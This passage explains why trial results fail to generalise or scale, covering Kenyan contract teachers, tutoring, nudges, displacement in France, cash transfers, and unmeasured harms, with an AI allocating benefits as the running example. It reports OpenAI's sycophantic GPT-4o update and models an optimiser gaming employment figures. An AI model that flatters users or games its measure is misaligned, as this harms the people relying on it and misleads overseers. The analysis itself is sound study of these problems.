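Researchers can also test a policy's mechanism, the behaviour that makes it work, separately from the details of any one programme. Peters and colleagues explain that supporters of this approach, such as Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, expect human behaviour to generalise better than whole programmes do. Michael Kremer and Alaka Holla noticed that small subsidies had surprisingly large effects on school attendance, and suggested that many families were close to the point where they could just afford school. If so,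 subsidies should have the largest effects among families near that point, and another country could use a household survey to estimate how many such families it has. This is close to what Deaton and Cartwright ask for.

A third reply is to run a trial in the place where the government wants to use the policy. This removes the need to decide whether another place is similar enough, a question on which official advice is often vague. An American education guide tells schools to look for trials in "school settings similar to yours" without defining "similar". But a local trial takes time and gives a less precise estimate. In a district with 400 jobseekers, the estimate would have a standard error of 5 points, the same as for the villagers in the example.

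Deaton, himself a critic, writes in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* that the two sides have learned from each other, at least to an extent. They still differ over what to assume when evidence is thin. Defenders tend to expect a well-established result to hold elsewhere unless there is a reason to doubt it, while Deaton and Cartwright want a reason to expect that it will. Deaton and Cartwright's rule is safer for an AI choosing a benefit system for millions of people, because the mean prediction error in Vivalt's data is larger than many worthwhile effects.

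### Trials in every town

An AI that could run trials everywhere would depend much less on results from other places. It could also combine each town's own result with the others, as the algorithm in Jordan did for its 16 groups. A standard formula for the estimate is

estimate for a town = w × local result + (1 − w) × average of all towns, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across towns and s is the standard error of the local result. Suppose τ is 4 points, the average effect is 6, and a town with 200 participants finds an effect of 14. Its standard error is about 7 points, so w, the weight on the local result, is 0.24 and the estimate is 7.9. Most of the town's apparent advantage was probably luck. With 5,000 participants, w would be about 0.9 and the estimate would be close to the local result.

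Such an AI could test support factors directly. In Bangladesh and Tamil Nadu, it could invite only mothers to nutrition classes in some villages, and mothers with their husbands and mothers-in-law in others. If inviting the relatives helped children only where mothers-in-law controlled the food, that would be strong evidence for an explanation the World Bank could only infer.

The AI would still need some theory to decide what to compare. Ten yes-or-no features of a town, such as whether it has a bus service or a large employer, can combine in 1,024 ways. With trials in 1,000 towns, the AI would have less than one town per combination on average. It would have to assume that most combinations don't matter, and the trials could check only some of those assumptions.

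Running trials in more towns would not show whether the results hold in other years, because trials run in the same year share interest rates, technology and national politics. Even a thousand trials during a boom would give almost no evidence about a policy's effects in a recession, although they would give precise results for the boom.

A policy can also change the conditions that made it work. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explains that a learned policy may work well in a new hospital at first, but its decisions change which situations arise and may lead to ones for which it has little data. Similarly, trials might correctly show that strict job-search duties work, but the duties could later produce so many half-hearted applications that employers stop reading any from the employment office.

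Zhao recommends continued monitoring and, if conditions change substantially, a review, a return to the old policy or a new trial. For the jobseekers, the AI could keep assigning 5% of people to programme B. In a region with 20,000 new jobseekers a year, that would be 1,000 people, enough to estimate A's lead with a standard error of about 1.6 points and probably to detect it if the 6-point lead vanished. But enrolling those people would take a year, and learning whether they had found work would take another. By then, about 38,000 jobseekers would have entered programme A when it no longer did more for employment than B.

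Monitoring also can't detect a change before it happens. To predict what strict job-search duties would do in a deeper recession than any in its data, an AI would need to know why they had worked. If they worked by pushing people to apply for vacancies that would otherwise have stayed empty, they would achieve little once those vacancies were gone. If they worked by keeping people in the habit of looking for work, some of the benefit might last until employers started hiring again.

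## Why do successful pilots shrink or fail when extended to everyone?

A policy can also stop working in the same place where researchers tested it, once a government extends it from a few hundred people to everyone. In *The Science of Using Science*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019) use the term "voltage effect" for when a programme does much less good at full scale than it did in a pilot, a small trial before a wider launch. They divide the possible causes into three groups: the pilot's result may have been partly luck, its participants may have had more to gain than other people, or the conditions may change as the programme grows.

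An AI learning from pilots would need to know which of these causes was responsible, because better delivery might restore a real effect but not one that was due to luck.

### Teachers hired by a charity and by a government

Kenya's contract teachers are extra teachers hired for short terms. They cost much less than civil-service teachers, and schools can drop them if they teach badly. In an earlier trial in western Kenya, where a non-governmental organisation ran the programme, pupils with contract teachers scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than pupils with civil-service teachers. In 2009 the government announced a national programme that would eventually employ 18,000 contract teachers.

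Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2013), in *Scaling Up What Works*, tested whether the government could get the same results. They randomly divided 192 schools from all eight provinces into three groups of 64. The Ministry of Education provided a contract teacher for each school in one group, the charity World Vision did so in another, and the third group, the control, got no extra teacher. After 17 months, maths and English scores were about 0.18 standard deviations higher in the charity's schools than in the control schools. The effect in the ministry's schools was about zero.

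The ministry was only slightly worse than the charity at hiring. At some point 88% of its schools had a contract teacher, compared with 86% of the charity's, but its posts were filled for 11.6 of the 17 months, compared with 13.0 for the charity's. Adjusting for this difference did not close the gap in scores. Differences between places didn't explain the gap either, since the charity's teachers were about as effective in one area as in another.

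Late pay may explain part of the gap. The ministry paid its teachers about three months late on average and the charity about two, and pupils improved less where the delays were longer. Taken at face value, the extra month accounts for a third of the gap.

Politics may also have contributed. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for contract teachers, and fought the government's plan with a lawsuit, street protests and a two-day strike. A union can ignore a few dozen temporary teachers, but 18,000 threaten its members' pay and are numerous enough to win permanent jobs. That prospect could weaken their incentive to teach well, because a short contract motivates a teacher only if she believes it might not be renewed. Teachers in the ministry's schools were more likely to say the union represented them, and pupils whose teachers said so improved less. Bold and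 colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because they randomised who employed the teachers but not pay delays or loyalty to the union.

J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports a more hopeful result from the same trial. One version of the government's programme, with higher salaries, central hiring and training for school committees, raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations. But only four schools had that version, and it was the best of eight versions, so its success could easily have been luck.

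Governments sometimes deliver a different programme from the one the pilot tested. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe two attempts to extend smaller classes after a large trial in Tennessee gave promising results. Tennessee gave its poorest districts money to shrink their classes, but the average class went only from 26 pupils to 25, and scores did not improve. California did shrink its classes, but it needed so many new teachers that it hired more who were inexperienced or not fully certified, which reduced the benefit. A pilot that needs ten good teachers can usually find them, so it won't reveal this kind of shortage.

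### Tutoring more pupils with the same money

After the COVID-19 pandemic, American schools expanded tutoring on an unprecedented scale. Earlier reviews of randomised trials had found gains of 0.3–0.4 SD, about a year's normal reading progress for older primary pupils. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) combined 265 trials, roughly three times as many as the largest earlier reviews, and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among American programmes assessed with standardised tests that the researchers running the trials had not written, the effect was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more.

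One likely reason is that larger programmes tend to dilute the tutoring, with more pupils per tutor and fewer hours per pupil. *The Trade-off between Quality and Quantity* describes an experiment on this in an American middle school. Pupils who had maths tutoring in pairs twice a week gained 0.23 SD. Groups of three that met three times a week, at the same cost per pupil, did not make the same gain.

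Expansion can also bring in pupils who benefit less, because a small programme can choose the pupils who most need a tutor, while a large one has to take others too. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out that researchers have reasons to start with the people who will benefit most besides wanting an impressive result, since people who expect to gain are easier to recruit and the trial therefore costs less. They cite fortified salt, which reduced anaemia in studies of adolescent women but had no effect in a later study of a broader population.

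Part of the decline may come from measuring effects in standard deviations (SD). Suppose tutoring raises test scores by 5 points everywhere. Among similar pupils whose scores have an SD of 10 points, that is an effect of 0.5 SD. In a larger, more mixed group with an SD of 15 points, the same gain is 0.33 SD. Kraft and colleagues think this may exaggerate the effects of small programmes.

Kraft and colleagues compared different programmes with one another, so their figures can't show how much any one programme's effect shrank as it grew. But the Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, says that researchers found tiny or no academic benefits from recent large tutoring programmes in Nashville and Washington, D.C., and that a later randomised study of more than 20,000 pupils had similar results. Kraft and colleagues found smaller declines among programmes that combined several recommended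 features. But schools usually expand on a limited budget, which pushes them to give up some of those features.

### Effects that were never so large

A nudge is a small change in how people get information or face a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. It leaves their options and financial incentives essentially the same. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with all the eligible trials from two "nudge units", teams that test nudges for American governments. The government sample had 126 trials covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

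Much of this gap arose before anyone scaled anything up. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the median nudge in the journals was tested on 484 people and the median government nudge on 10,006. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 points, and researchers test it on 484 people alongside an equally large control group in which 26% take the action. The standard error is

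√(2 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 484), or about 2.8 percentage points

The result will then be statistically significant only if the measured effect is above about 5.5 points. If journals publish only significant increases, every published estimate of this nudge will be at least about four times the true effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimated in 2020 that a trial without a significant result had only about a one-in-ten chance of being written up and published. In the 2022 version, they attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while governments more often sent letters or emails.

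An AI that learned about nudges from journals would probably expect too much of them. People did. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to guess the average effect in the government trials, the median answer was 4 points. Practitioners who worked on nudges guessed 1.95. (An effect of 1.4 points can still be worth having, since an extra sentence in a letter costs almost nothing.)

Publishing every trial would not fully solve the problem, because governments pick the policies with the best trial results. The best of many results tends to be partly luck, like the highest of the AI's 1,000 forecasts in the earlier example. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues make the same point about competing scientists. Each scientist's result may be right on average, but the largest is biased upwards, and the bias grows with the number of scientists.

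They propose repeating trials until the probability that a programme works is at least 95%. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposed programmes work, and each is tested in a trial that passes 80% of working programmes and 5% of useless ones. About 8 working programmes and 4 or 5 useless ones will pass, so a programme that has passed one trial has only about a 64% chance of working. If it passes a second, independent trial of the same quality, the chance rises to about 97%.

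### Jobs taken from other jobseekers

Repeating the jobseeker trial would not show whether programme A creates jobs or only changes who gets them. Suppose that 530 of every 1,000 jobseekers in each group would find work if everyone were in the same programme. Half of the jobseekers then join programme A, apply for more vacancies, and take 30 jobs that people in programme B would have got.

| | Programme A | Programme B | Total in work |
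|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the same programme | 530 | 530 | 1,060 |
| Half in each programme | 560 | 500 | 1,060 |

In the trial, 560 people are in work against 500, a lead of 6 percentage points, but total employment has not changed. If the government puts everyone in A, jobseekers will compete on equal terms again and 530 per 1,000 will find work. The expected gain of 60 jobs per 1,000 disappears, even though the trial measured the gap between the groups correctly.

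The treatment effect Y(A) − Y(B) treats each person's outcome as depending only on her own programme. Here it also depends on how many other people are in A. Let E(A, p) be the employment rate among people in A when a share p of local jobseekers are in A, and E(B, p) the rate among people in B. The trial measures

E(A, ½) − E(B, ½) = 56% − 50% = 6 points

But a government choosing between the programmes needs to know

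E(A, 1) − E(B, 0) = 53% − 53% = 0 points

A trial with 200,000 jobseekers instead of 2,000 would estimate the first quantity ten times more precisely but give no information about the second. Economists call changes like this general-equilibrium effects. These changes in prices, wages or jobs across a whole economy become visible only when a policy covers many people.

*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) measured displacement in a real programme. The French government had hired private agencies to give intensive help to educated young people who had been out of work for months. Each adviser had about 30 clients instead of the usual 120. The researchers first randomly chose what share of the eligible jobseekers in each of 235 local labour markets would be offered the help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then chose the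 individuals by lot. This let them compare two control groups, jobseekers who weren't offered help in areas with the programme and jobseekers in areas without it, to see how many jobs the first group lost to participants.

After eight months, people offered the help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than others in the same areas, according to J-PAL. By twelve months this advantage had disappeared. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the early gains came partly at the expense of people not offered the help, especially where jobs were scarce, and that the programme had very little net benefit.

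Preliminary figures from Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) show how much an ordinary trial could have overstated the programme's benefit. Unemployed men offered the programme were 5.1 percentage points more likely to find lasting work than other unemployed men in the same areas. But those other men were 3.9 points less likely to find it than men in areas with no programme. The net gain was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. To their surprise, the researchers found no such displacement among women.

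A program's wider effects can also be good. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 that GiveDirectly made to more than 10,500 poor households in Kenya. Across the 653 villages in the study, two-thirds of villages got payments in some clusters and one-third in others. At their peak, the payments added more than 15% to the local economy of the villages that received them.

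Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, about as large a gain as among recipients. Recipients had spent much of their money at local businesses, whose owners and workers then had more to spend. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, perhaps because many shops and mills had been idle between customers and could sell more without hiring. Each dollar paid out increased local economic activity by about $2.50. A trial that used the recipients' neighbours as its control group would have missed most of the gain in spending, whereas in France the same mistake would have made the programme look much better than it was.

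The Kenyan result would not necessarily hold for a national benefit. The money came from donors abroad, but a government would have to raise it through taxes or borrowing, which might reduce spending elsewhere. The payments were also less than 0.1% of Kenya's national income, too little to affect interest rates or the currency. (One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.)

### Making the first trial more like the real thing

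Researchers can avoid some of these surprises by giving each policy to whole towns or markets. If everyone in half the towns joined A and everyone in the other half joined B, about 530 per 1,000 would find work in both groups, and researchers would correctly find no difference. But assigning whole towns makes the estimate less precise, as the example of 20 towns showed. To match the original trial's precision, they would need about 60 towns of 100 jobseekers each.

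The towns must also be separate enough. Innovations for Poverty Action's guide *Designing Scalable and Generalizable Evaluations* (2025) explains that this design assumes most spillovers stay within the units. That assumption failed in Kenya, where the average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages and local businesses' sales depended heavily on how much money reached the surrounding area, regardless of how much their own village got. Comparing paid villages with unpaid ones would have missed some of the benefit. For French graduates looking for professional jobs, even a city might be too small a unit.

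To avoid testing a programme with unusually good staff, the guide also suggests that researchers decide which staff would be acceptable if the programme went national, then choose the pilot's staff at random from that pool.

In *Will It Scale?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), List and Omar Al-Ubaydli explain that a typical pilot compares option A, no programme, with option B, the programme under the best conditions. List calls for adding "Option C", the programme under the conditions it would face at full scale. When List and colleagues opened a preschool near Chicago to test a curriculum, they recruited the sort of teachers who would normally work in such a district, along with a few outstanding ones. If the curriculum had worked only with the outstanding teachers, they would have learned this before thousands of schools adopted it.

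Economists have proposed using AI to generate the conditions that trials should test, with early education as their example. This seems a good use for a language model. A model given information about Kenya's teachers' union and the ministry's payroll might well have suggested testing a version in which teachers were paid late, or one in which they expected permanent jobs. Researchers could then have measured how much each condition mattered, which Bold and colleagues could only infer.

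The case for Option C rests mostly on examples of pilots that failed without it, not on comparisons showing that pilots designed this way scale better. It also costs more, and Al-Ubaydli and List worry that governments will give the larger grants to famous universities. Some failures appear only when a programme is large. In a small trial in Seattle, Uber passengers who got $5 coupons took enough extra rides to pay for the discount. When the company offered coupons to more passengers, there weren't enough drivers, fares and waiting times went up, and demand fell overall. A trial of a few hundred people would not have revealed this, even with realistic staff and customers.

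### Twelve tests of one tutoring programme

Another approach is to keep experimenting after the programme has started. Angrist, Cullen and Magat (2025), in *Cheaper (and more effective) by the dozen*, did this in Botswana with a programme that teaches arithmetic to primary pupils by phone. Earlier trials had shown that it worked. Between 2021 and 2024 they ran one trial in each of 12 school terms, with 14,818 pupils in all. In each trial, which website companies would call an A/B test, they randomly assigned households to the current version or to a version with one change, then tested the children at the end of the term.

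| Change | Number of tests | Effect on learning (SD) | Change in cost per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-minute call every two weeks, not 20 minutes weekly | 2 | −0.03, −0.05 | −$3.57 |
| Different tutors, not the same one | 2 | −0.06, −0.02 | −$1.50 |
| Call centre assigns the tutors | 1 | −0.01 | −$2.82 |
| Maths problems by text message | 1 | 0.12 | +$0.18 |
| Video lessons | 1 | 0.02 | +$0.87 |
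| Homework by text message | 1 | 0.08 | +$0.71 |
| Motivational messages | 2 | 0.05, 0.01 | +$0.04, +$0.13 |
| Parent or other carer leads half the call | 2 | 0.25, 0.20 | +$0.38, +$0.47 |

Angrist and colleagues count seven of the tests as successes, including the two in which a parent or other carer took over the second half of the call and worked through problems with the child. Both produced large, statistically significant gains at almost no cost. This is strong evidence for the kind of improvement that a single large trial of the original programme would never have revealed.

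The other five successes are the five tests of cost cuts. Angrist and colleagues count them as successes because costs fell by 5–11% without a statistically significant drop in learning. But all five estimated effects on learning are slightly negative, with an average of −0.036 SD (95% interval about −0.09 to 0.02). In the original trial in Botswana, the whole programme had raised learning by 0.12 SD. If that average is right, the cuts reduced the programme's effect by almost a third to save about a tenth of the cost or less. The estimates are too imprecise to confirm or rule out a loss of that size.

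Because the programme adopted the changes one after another, the estimated losses from calling less often, changing tutors and using a call centre would add up to about 0.09 SD. Each loss is too small for one term's test to detect. A system that accepted every cheaper version whose test showed no significant loss could therefore gradually remove most of what made a programme work.

Angrist and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing can prevent the voltage drop and even reverse it. Their tests support that only indirectly. No group went without tutoring, so they could not check whether the programme as a whole became more effective. It also did not grow much during the tests, with between 670 and 1,684 pupils enrolled each term. Governments in Botswana, India and the Philippines are now expanding it, which will be a harder test. (All three researchers work for Youth Impact, the organisation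 that runs the programme.)

### What an AI could fix by experimenting all the time

An AI that kept testing policies across a whole country would avoid several of these problems. It would learn what strict job-search duties do when ordinary employment offices impose them on ordinary jobseekers, without having to extrapolate from a charity's results. It could record every trial, including the failures, as the nudge units did. It would still overestimate whichever version looked best, but it could correct the estimate by testing that version again on new people. It could also keep a small group on the original programme for years to see whether a series of cheap changes had added up to a serious loss.

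Testing more often doesn't help with displacement, though. Suppose the AI tries a new version of the job-search duties on half of all jobseekers, finds that 560 per 1,000 of them are in work compared with 500 per 1,000 of the rest, gives the new version to everyone, and then tests another. If each version only helps its users beat other jobseekers to the same vacancies, then after ten rounds the AI will have recorded ten gains of 6 percentage points, but 530 per 1,000 jobseekers will still be finding work, and looking for a job will have become steadily more demanding.

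The AI could detect this by copying the French design and varying the share of people in the new programme from town to town. But it would have to know to do this, and it would have to wait, because the gain seen eight months into the French programme was gone four months later.

Effects that spread through a whole country are harder to measure, because there is no second country to compare it with. The teachers' union in Kenya reacted to the national plan, and its reaction seems to have changed how teachers behaved even in the trial's own schools. Taxes, interest rates and employers' attitudes can also change everywhere at once. The AI could track total employment after giving everyone a new programme. But if employment fell by 2 points that year, it couldn't tell whether the programme was the cause, because, like Connecticut's governor, it would have only one figure from before the change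 and one from after.

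## What happens to harms that the trial did not measure?

An AI that tracked total employment would notice a fall, because governments count the people in work, but it would miss a harm that nobody counts. The jobseeker trial recorded only employment and life satisfaction. If programme A also pushed some jobseekers to borrow from relatives, who then fell behind on their own rent, the trial data would look the same. A score built from the two recorded outcomes gives every other consequence a weight of zero.

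Trials miss harms for four main reasons. Some harms fall on people outside the trial, some appear after the last survey, some are too rare to show up among a few thousand participants, and some affect things that have no accepted measure, such as trust or dignity.

### Harm to people outside the programme

In 2009 the Philippines began paying cash to poor households, and the pilot included a randomised evaluation. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, studied children whose families did not get the money. The programme raised stunting among these children by 11 percentage points, or 34%, which implies that about 43% were stunted, when about 32% would have been without the programme. A stunted child is very short for her age, usually because she has eaten poorly for a long time.

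Higher food prices seem to have caused the harm. An earlier World Bank version, *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children*, estimates that village income rose by 15% where the programme covered a typical share of households. Families spent some of this money on food, and perishable foods became more expensive in some markets. According to a World Bank presentation, these foods are rich in protein, and transport costs affect how much their prices rise. Families outside the programme paid the higher prices without any extra income. The harm was larger in remote villages and where the payments added more to village income, and it persisted two and a half years after the programme began.

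In the Kenyan study of one-off payments, prices barely moved and neighbours gained. An AI that had learned from that study that cash helps neighbours would have been badly wrong about these Philippine villages.

If a trial used such neighbours as its control group, and stunting among recipients' children stayed at 32%, the payments would appear to have cut stunting by 11 points. Similarly, jobs taken from people in B counted as gains for programme A in the jobseeker trial. Filmer and colleagues found the harm only because the evaluation had collected data on children the programme was not meant to affect.

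### Effects that arrive late

Tennessee provides free pre-school for four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 of its sites had more applicants than places and admitted children at random. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of the applicants. At the end of the pre-school year, children who had attended did better on tests, especially in early literacy. A year later most of that advantage had gone, and it then turned into a growing disadvantage.

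| Effect of being offered a place (SD) | Third grade | Sixth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.13 |
| Maths | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Science | −0.10 | −0.13 |

These figures understate the effect of attending, because about a third of the children on the waiting lists got in anyway and some of those offered a place did not attend. Durkin and colleagues estimate that attending lowered sixth-grade maths scores by 0.33 SD. By the end of sixth grade, 27% of the children offered a place had a recorded disciplinary offence, compared with 23% of those not offered one.

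The early gains are less certain than the later losses because the researchers could test only the 1,076 children whose parents had agreed, while the later scores came from state records for nearly all the children. But other states' pre-schools have produced similar early gains, and Tennessee's compared well with them. *Impact of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* (2022), a companion study of the early gains, describes the later reversal as striking and unexpected.

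Durkin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that pre-schools concentrate on skills that can be learned completely, such as the 26 letters of the alphabet, which other children soon learn in kindergarten. Vocabulary, reasoning and attention matter more later on, but they are harder to teach and to test. The second is that a class of 20 four-year-olds needs a lot of control by adults, which may give children less practice at controlling themselves. Most of the children who did not attend were at home with a parent or another carer. If either explanation is right, the early tests measured the skills that pre-school improved but not the ones it neglected.

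The sixth-grade results may not be final either. A study of siblings found that Head Start, the federal pre-school programme, improved adult outcomes even though its effect on test scores had faded. But a later analysis with more recent children found mostly negative effects.

A trial can also miss benefits that appear late. Between 1994 and 1998, the American government ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity with about 4,600 families in public housing in very poor neighbourhoods. It offered some of them, chosen at random, a rent voucher that they could use only in an area with a poverty rate below 10%. Early studies found that adults' health improved but that neither adults nor older children earned more, and some people concluded that neighbourhoods matter little for economic success.

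Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, returned to the experiment once the youngest children were old enough to work. At all five sites, children who had moved when young earned more as adults. Those who had moved between the ages of 13 and 18 gained nothing or lost slightly. Chetty and colleagues estimate that a child who moves at eight gains about $302,000 in lifetime earnings, and they calculate that the extra tax would more than cover the additional cost of the voucher.

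An AI that judged both programmes on test scores and earnings after a year or two would have expanded the pre-schools and dropped the vouchers. More participants would have made it more confident in both decisions.

### Harms too rare to see

Suppose 3,000 people join programme A, and researchers check how many of them become homeless after losing a payment. They find none. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that still has a 5% chance of producing no cases is the solution to

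(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule of 3/n to surgeons who report operations without complications. By the same rule, a trial of 3,000 people that finds no cases of a harm can't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. In a country that put 50 million people under the policy, that risk would mean 50,000 people harmed, though the true number could also be zero.

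A harm that also happens without the policy is even harder to detect. Suppose 2 in 1,000 jobseekers become homeless each year under programme A and 1 in 1,000 under programme B. In the original trial, with 1,000 people in each programme, researchers would expect two cases in A and one in B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 23,500 people in each programme.

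An AI that experimented across a whole national benefit system could reach that number, so scale helps with this problem. But somebody would still have to record homelessness and link the records to the trial. The rule of 3/n applies only to events that researchers looked for, because a lack of recorded cases puts no limit on the risk if nobody checked.

### Harms without a gauge

Strict duties might also make jobseekers feel that officials regard them as cheats. Researchers could ask jobseekers to rate, from 0 to 10, how respectfully officials treated them. This would be much better than not asking, but a one-point drop would not show how serious the loss was, or whether two people who answered 6 meant the same thing. The comparison would miss some losses entirely. If news of the strict duties reduced trust in the employment office equally in both programmes, the measured difference between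 them would be zero.

Other qualities could be measured, but nobody has built a way to measure them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this as part of what went wrong with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. For this update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well in the usual automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company decided to trust the users' response.

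The rollout finished on 25 April. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests before launch tracked it. The company thinks the new changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it published no figures from the tests, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The A/B test seems to have correctly shown that the users who tried the model liked it, so testing it on more users would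 have made the wrong decision look safer.

### Why optimising makes it worse

Economists and computer scientists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Donald Campbell, who proposed the experimenting society, published a similar warning in the 1970s about using social indicators to make decisions.

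Unmeasured harms can grow, partly because people shift their effort toward what is measured and rewarded. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to drill the basic skills in the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed mathematically that this could happen.

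In a simple version of their model, a teacher is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and an hour of test practice tires her exactly as much as an hour of discussion. If test practice raises her pay even slightly and discussion does not, she gains by spending every hour on test practice. On a fixed salary she has no reason to prefer either, so she can divide her time as the school wishes. More generally, they find that the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for someone's time, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be, and that sometimes it is best to offer no reward.

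An AI that judged employment offices by how many jobseekers found work would give advisers a reason to spend less time with people who needed help with debt or illness before they could look for a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work, so that one employee has a strong incentive to do the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest on a fixed salary. This works only if the tasks can be separated. Even without a bonus, an AI with a fixed budget and a score based on employment would improve its score by moving money out of any service whose benefits nobody measured.

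Selection also causes trouble, even if nobody changes their behaviour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a simple model:

measure = goal + mismatch

The mismatch is whatever the measure gets wrong about a policy, such as an uncounted harm. Suppose an AI tests 50 designs for a benefit. Their true effects, with every harm included, follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an SD of 0.1. The mismatches follow the same distribution and are independent of the true effects. The measured effects then have an SD of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.141. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 SDs above the mean, so the best-looking design will have a measured effect of about

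2.25 × 0.141 = 0.32

True effects vary as much as the mismatches between the measure and the goal, so on average half of the apparent gain is real, and the design's true gain is about 0.16. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the real share of the apparent gain is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. In this example ρ is 0.71, so ρ² is 0.5.

The AI could not discover the error by repeating the trial. A repeat corrects for luck, as do the statistical methods in *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024), but neither corrects for harms that the trial did not measure. If the AI tested the winning design again on a million new people, it would measure 0.32 again, because the second trial would leave out the same harms.

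Choosing by the measure is still worthwhile here, because a design picked at random would be worth nothing on average, and the AI could have gained only about 0.22 even if it had known every true effect. Searching 1,000 designs would also help, since the best-looking one would score about 0.46 and be worth about 0.23.

This reassuring result depends on the mismatches between the measure and the goal being normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that in that case, the measure loses its value only very slowly as selection becomes stricter. But when extreme mismatches are common enough compared with extreme true effects, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so stricter selection does harm.

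Suppose we change the example so that 1 design in 50 improves the measured result while doing harm, for instance by driving the people who are hardest to employ off the register so that the figures omit them. Such a design has a measured effect of 0.6 and a true effect of −0.2. The other designs are as before.

| Designs tested | Chance that at least one games the measure | Average measured effect of the winner | Average true effect of the winner |
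|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 0.60 | −0.20 |

As the AI tries more designs, its measured results improve while the actual results get worse. A human department comparing five designs could usually have relied on the same measure without trouble.

Not every measure fails like this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, says that the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. An AI that could rewrite the eligibility rules, the forms and the advisers' instructions would have many more ways to game employment figures than one that could change only the size of a payment. But researchers usually learn how often extreme mismatches occur only after they have found a few.

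### Measuring more outcomes

The most obvious remedy is to measure more outcomes. Evaluators of a cash programme could record food prices and measure the neighbours' children, and a jobseeker trial could track debt, evictions and hospital visits. Much of this is cheap when governments already hold the records.

Measuring many outcomes produces false alarms. If a policy has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers often respond by demanding stronger evidence for each outcome, but this makes real harms easier to miss. It would be better to accept some false alarms about harms and retest those outcomes on new people, which an AI that runs trials continuously could easily do. Retesting would not settle how much each harm should count against the benefits.

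A longer list of measured harms also makes it harder to improve the score by doing damage elsewhere, but only if that damage is on the list. OpenAI's tests covered many things but not sycophancy, which the company was able to add once it knew to look for it.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose a way to estimate long-term effects without waiting for them. A surrogate is an early outcome that stands in for a later one, as tumour size does for survival in cancer trials. The method combines several surrogates:

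1. Researchers take an older dataset that contains both the early outcomes and the long-term outcome.
2. They use it to predict the long-term outcome from the early ones. The prediction is the surrogate index.
3. They calculate the index for everyone in the new trial and compare the groups.

For example, suppose older records show that people with a job after one year are 40 percentage points more likely than similar people without one to have a job after nine years. Programme A's 6-point lead after a year would then imply a lead of 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 points, after nine years.

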